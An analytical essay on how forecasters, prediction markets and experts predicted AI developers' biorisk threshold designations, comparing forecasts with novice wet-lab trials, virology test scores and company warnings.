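P(yes) = P(strong model tested) × P(cannot rule it out, given such a model) × P(announcement counts, given both)

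Ana and Ben are hypothetical forecasters. Ana knows laboratory work well. She correctly expects the next model to do well on biology tests but leave most novices unable to make a weapon, and she assumes the developer will say so. Ben wrongly thinks the model will be able to guide almost anyone through making one.

| | Strong model tested | Cannot rule it out | Announcement counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
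| Ana | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 30% |
| Ben | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 81% |

The developer tests the model, can't rule out the danger and adds safeguards as a precaution. If the question resolves yes, Ana scores 0.48 and Ben 0.04 (lower is better), even though Ana was right about the model. If the person resolving it requires a finding that the model is dangerous, the question resolves no, and the same forecasts score 0.09 for Ana and 0.66 for Ben.

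Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also produce a low forecast even when each step seems likely. Someone who gives each of the three steps a two-in-three chance gets (2/3)³, or about 30%, and the survey's median on CBRN was 30%. The respondents may not have strongly doubted any one step. This method requires care with the second factor, the chance of failing to rule the threshold out *given* a strong model. That chance should be close to 1 if the model is good enough to do well on all the tests.

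### Did respondents underrate the help to novices?

Epoch AI attributes the low CBRN forecast mainly to two views in respondents' written reasons. Many argued that models would struggle to develop truly new threats, which Epoch thinks is right. They also didn't expect models to give non-experts meaningful help, which Epoch thinks was wrong.

The best test of that second belief came from Active Site, the non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, whose preliminary results Google had considered for Gemini 3 Pro. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the full trial. From late June to late August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, tried to carry out the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They had a fully equipped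 laboratory but no protocols or teacher. All of them could use the internet, but only half could use AI models. These were the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. However, the AI group got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

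OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in the middle of this trial, so the results apply to roughly the models that forecasters had to judge. They suggest that people who doubted that models help novices were closer to the truth than Epoch allows, at least for physical work. The trial doesn't refute Epoch's example, GPT-5.2, which came out months later. It also measured help only with physical work. For biology tasks done at a computer, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that models let people with limited training perform at or above expert level.

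Other forecasters made the opposite mistake from the one Epoch describes. Before the trial's results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
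| 17 virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts, median | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, of whom there were only 17, knew the most about the work but overestimated the novices by the most. At the predicted 27% success rate, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded, but only four did. The predicted ratio between the groups, 2.25 (27% divided by 12%), is harder to fault because it falls within the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. That interval is wide because the trial had only nine successes in total.

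The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study did not answer the AI 2025 survey, whose respondents may have been more sceptical. Still, the study's results make it hard to believe that forecasters in general underrated practical help to novices.

### What 46 experts expected of a virology test

Epoch AI supports its explanation with a study in which, it says, superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated uplift. This is almost certainly the study summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The participants' underestimates in that study mainly concerned a test score.

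The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 skilled general forecasters. Each estimated the chance that people would cause, accidentally or deliberately, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated how that chance would change if AI gained each of thirteen hypothetical capabilities or if various protective measures were in place, and predicted when the capabilities would arrive.

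One of the capabilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model could match that team. Most participants expected a model to reach this level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Individual virologists do much worse than the best team. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them.

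Skilled people expected the test result at least five years later than it came, and other skilled people expected novices to have about five times as much success in the laboratory as they did. Both errors matter for the safeguard forecasts, but the first matters more because in the summer of 2025 the developers had test scores and expert opinions to go on, but no published laboratory trial of this size. Rising scores make it harder for a company to show that its model is safe, whatever a novice could do with it.

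A developer who agreed with the study's experts would have good reason to add safeguards on the basis of scores alone, before it had proof. The experts thought a model that matched the best virologists would multiply the risk by five, and that protections could undo most of the added danger. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if companies guarded their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

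This is still consistent with a weaker version of Epoch's explanation, in which respondents underestimated how well models would do on biology tests. They weren't pessimistic about tests in general. Their median forecasts were close to the final scores on a machine learning research benchmark (1.1 against 1.13) and on FrontierMath (40% against 40.7%), though they underestimated scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, by 20 percentage points.

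### Three other explanations for the 30%

Epoch AI reports that some respondents expected OpenAI to avoid reporting higher risk. It thinks this played only a small role in the forecasts, because the same reasoning would apply to the other risk areas. But the incentive differed between areas. A Medium score in cybersecurity or autonomy had almost no consequences for OpenAI, while a High score in CBRN or persuasion called for stronger protections, so a company tempted to under-report would have done it in those two areas first. The median forecasts fit this explanation, at 60% and 65% for the two Medium questions and 30% and 40% for the two High ones, but they would look the same if respondents simply thought High was harder to reach. The suspicion turned out to be wrong, since OpenAI applied the High label when it could have cited a lack of definitive evidence as a reason not to.

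OpenAI applied the High label because it could not rule out the danger, which was much more likely to happen than a novice succeeding with a weapon and OpenAI then confirming it. Respondents imagining a confirmed case is probably the most important reason the forecasts were too low, though the evidence is indirect. Epoch's summary of their written reasons covers new threats, help for novices and OpenAI's incentives, but doesn't mention anyone considering a High label without a finding. The summary could easily have left out a rare argument, though it would probably have included a common one.

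On Manifold, the user cash had written "without hedging" into a question's rules but overlooked the possibility of a hedged activation until a trader pointed it out. Most survey respondents probably hadn't thought of it either. Their oversight was more understandable, because OpenAI's published procedure in the winter of 2024–25 did not describe hedged activations.

Ambiguous wording explains little of the survey's 30% forecast. OpenAI dropped its "pre-mitigation score" and its CBRN category three months after the survey closed, so respondents had no particular reason to lower their answers because of the change. The ambiguity probably explains more on Metaculus, where people could still change their forecasts and the prediction later fell from 40% to 10%.

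*AI and Biological Risk*, written after GPT-5 came out, gives 65% for the same question. It may have linked to the Harvard group's copy of the question, which stood at exactly 65% when it closed in February. If so, the figure is an old forecast by ten students and doesn't show a rise after the designation.

The 30% forecast may also have been sensible in January 2025, even though the event then happened. The Harvard group's forecast of 65% a few weeks later shows that informed people could reasonably disagree by a factor of two. But bad luck alone is a less likely explanation, because respondents had in front of them a procedure that seemed to require a finding, and experts at the time expected the relevant test results in the 2030s.

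### What the crowds added to the developers' warnings

Anthropic and OpenAI both warned in late February 2025 that they were close to their thresholds. Forecasts made before then should show whether the crowds knew something the companies hadn't said, while later forecasts show whether people took the warnings into account.

| Warning | Question | Last forecast before | First known forecast after |
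|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 24 February | ASL-3 model released in 2025 | 53%, 31 January | 81%, 17 May |
| | Unhedged ASL-3 announcement in 2025 | 75%, 31 January | 72%, 12 April |
| | First credible report of ASL-3 in the second or third quarter of 2025 | 17%, mid-December | 48%, April |
| OpenAI, 25 February | OpenAI High in CBRN in 2025 | 30% in the survey, 65% at Harvard | 40% on Metaculus, 8 July |

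In the first row, the odds of a YES rose from about 1.1:1 to about 4.3:1 (81%), and the Brier score improved from 0.22 to 0.04. Other news may have contributed, but much of the market's final accuracy seems to have come from Anthropic. One paragraph of the company's report could have raised a reader's estimate most of the way to 81%.

The price in the second row fell slightly after the same warning, when it should have risen. The more likely explanation is that too few people were trading for the price to react. Traders may instead have foreseen that a precaution would be hedged and lowered the price, but no commenter on the page said so, and traders had been willing to pay 0.75 in January.

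That market contains the only sign of traders acting before a warning. Its price rose from 59% in mid-December to 65% on 10 January and 75% at the end of January, before Anthropic said anything about its next model. OpenAI had announced o3 in December, and traders may have concluded that Anthropic's models would improve as quickly. The rise is only modest evidence of foresight, because the market had just 20 traders when the price was 59% and 27 by April. The 53% in the busier market was only slightly higher than the "maybe 50% odds" that Anthropic's security chief had already given in public.

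The OpenAI row compares three different groups, so it can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Still, the 40% forecast was low for early July, given what OpenAI and Anthropic had announced by then. The survey's respondents had reacted to a developer's news on FrontierMath, where their median forecast was about 30 points too low before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10 points too high afterwards. The Metaculus forecasters, if they were still paying attention, reacted much less.

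A forecaster who said 80% whenever a developer warned that a threshold was near would have scored 0.04 on ASL-3, the same as the market in May. On OpenAI's High designation, the same rule would also have scored 0.04 if a precautionary designation counts, compared with 0.36 for Metaculus. But it would have scored 0.64 on Google's cyber threshold, because Google warned in May 2025 that a model might reach it within a few months and reported no such model by the end of the year. The rule's average across the three cases is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

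The 80% figure was also chosen in hindsight, and the three warnings weren't equally strong. OpenAI expected to cross its threshold, Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need the safeguards, and Google wrote only that a revision might reach its threshold. A good crowd would reflect these differences in its probabilities. Nobody seems to have asked a crowd about Google's cyber threshold, so there is no forecast to compare with the warning that most needed correcting.

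Traders on Manifold gave a date, which the February warnings had not. Their April median for the first credible report of an ASL-3 model was only one quarter too late. This was useful to anyone planning around the event, although the forecast came from eight people.
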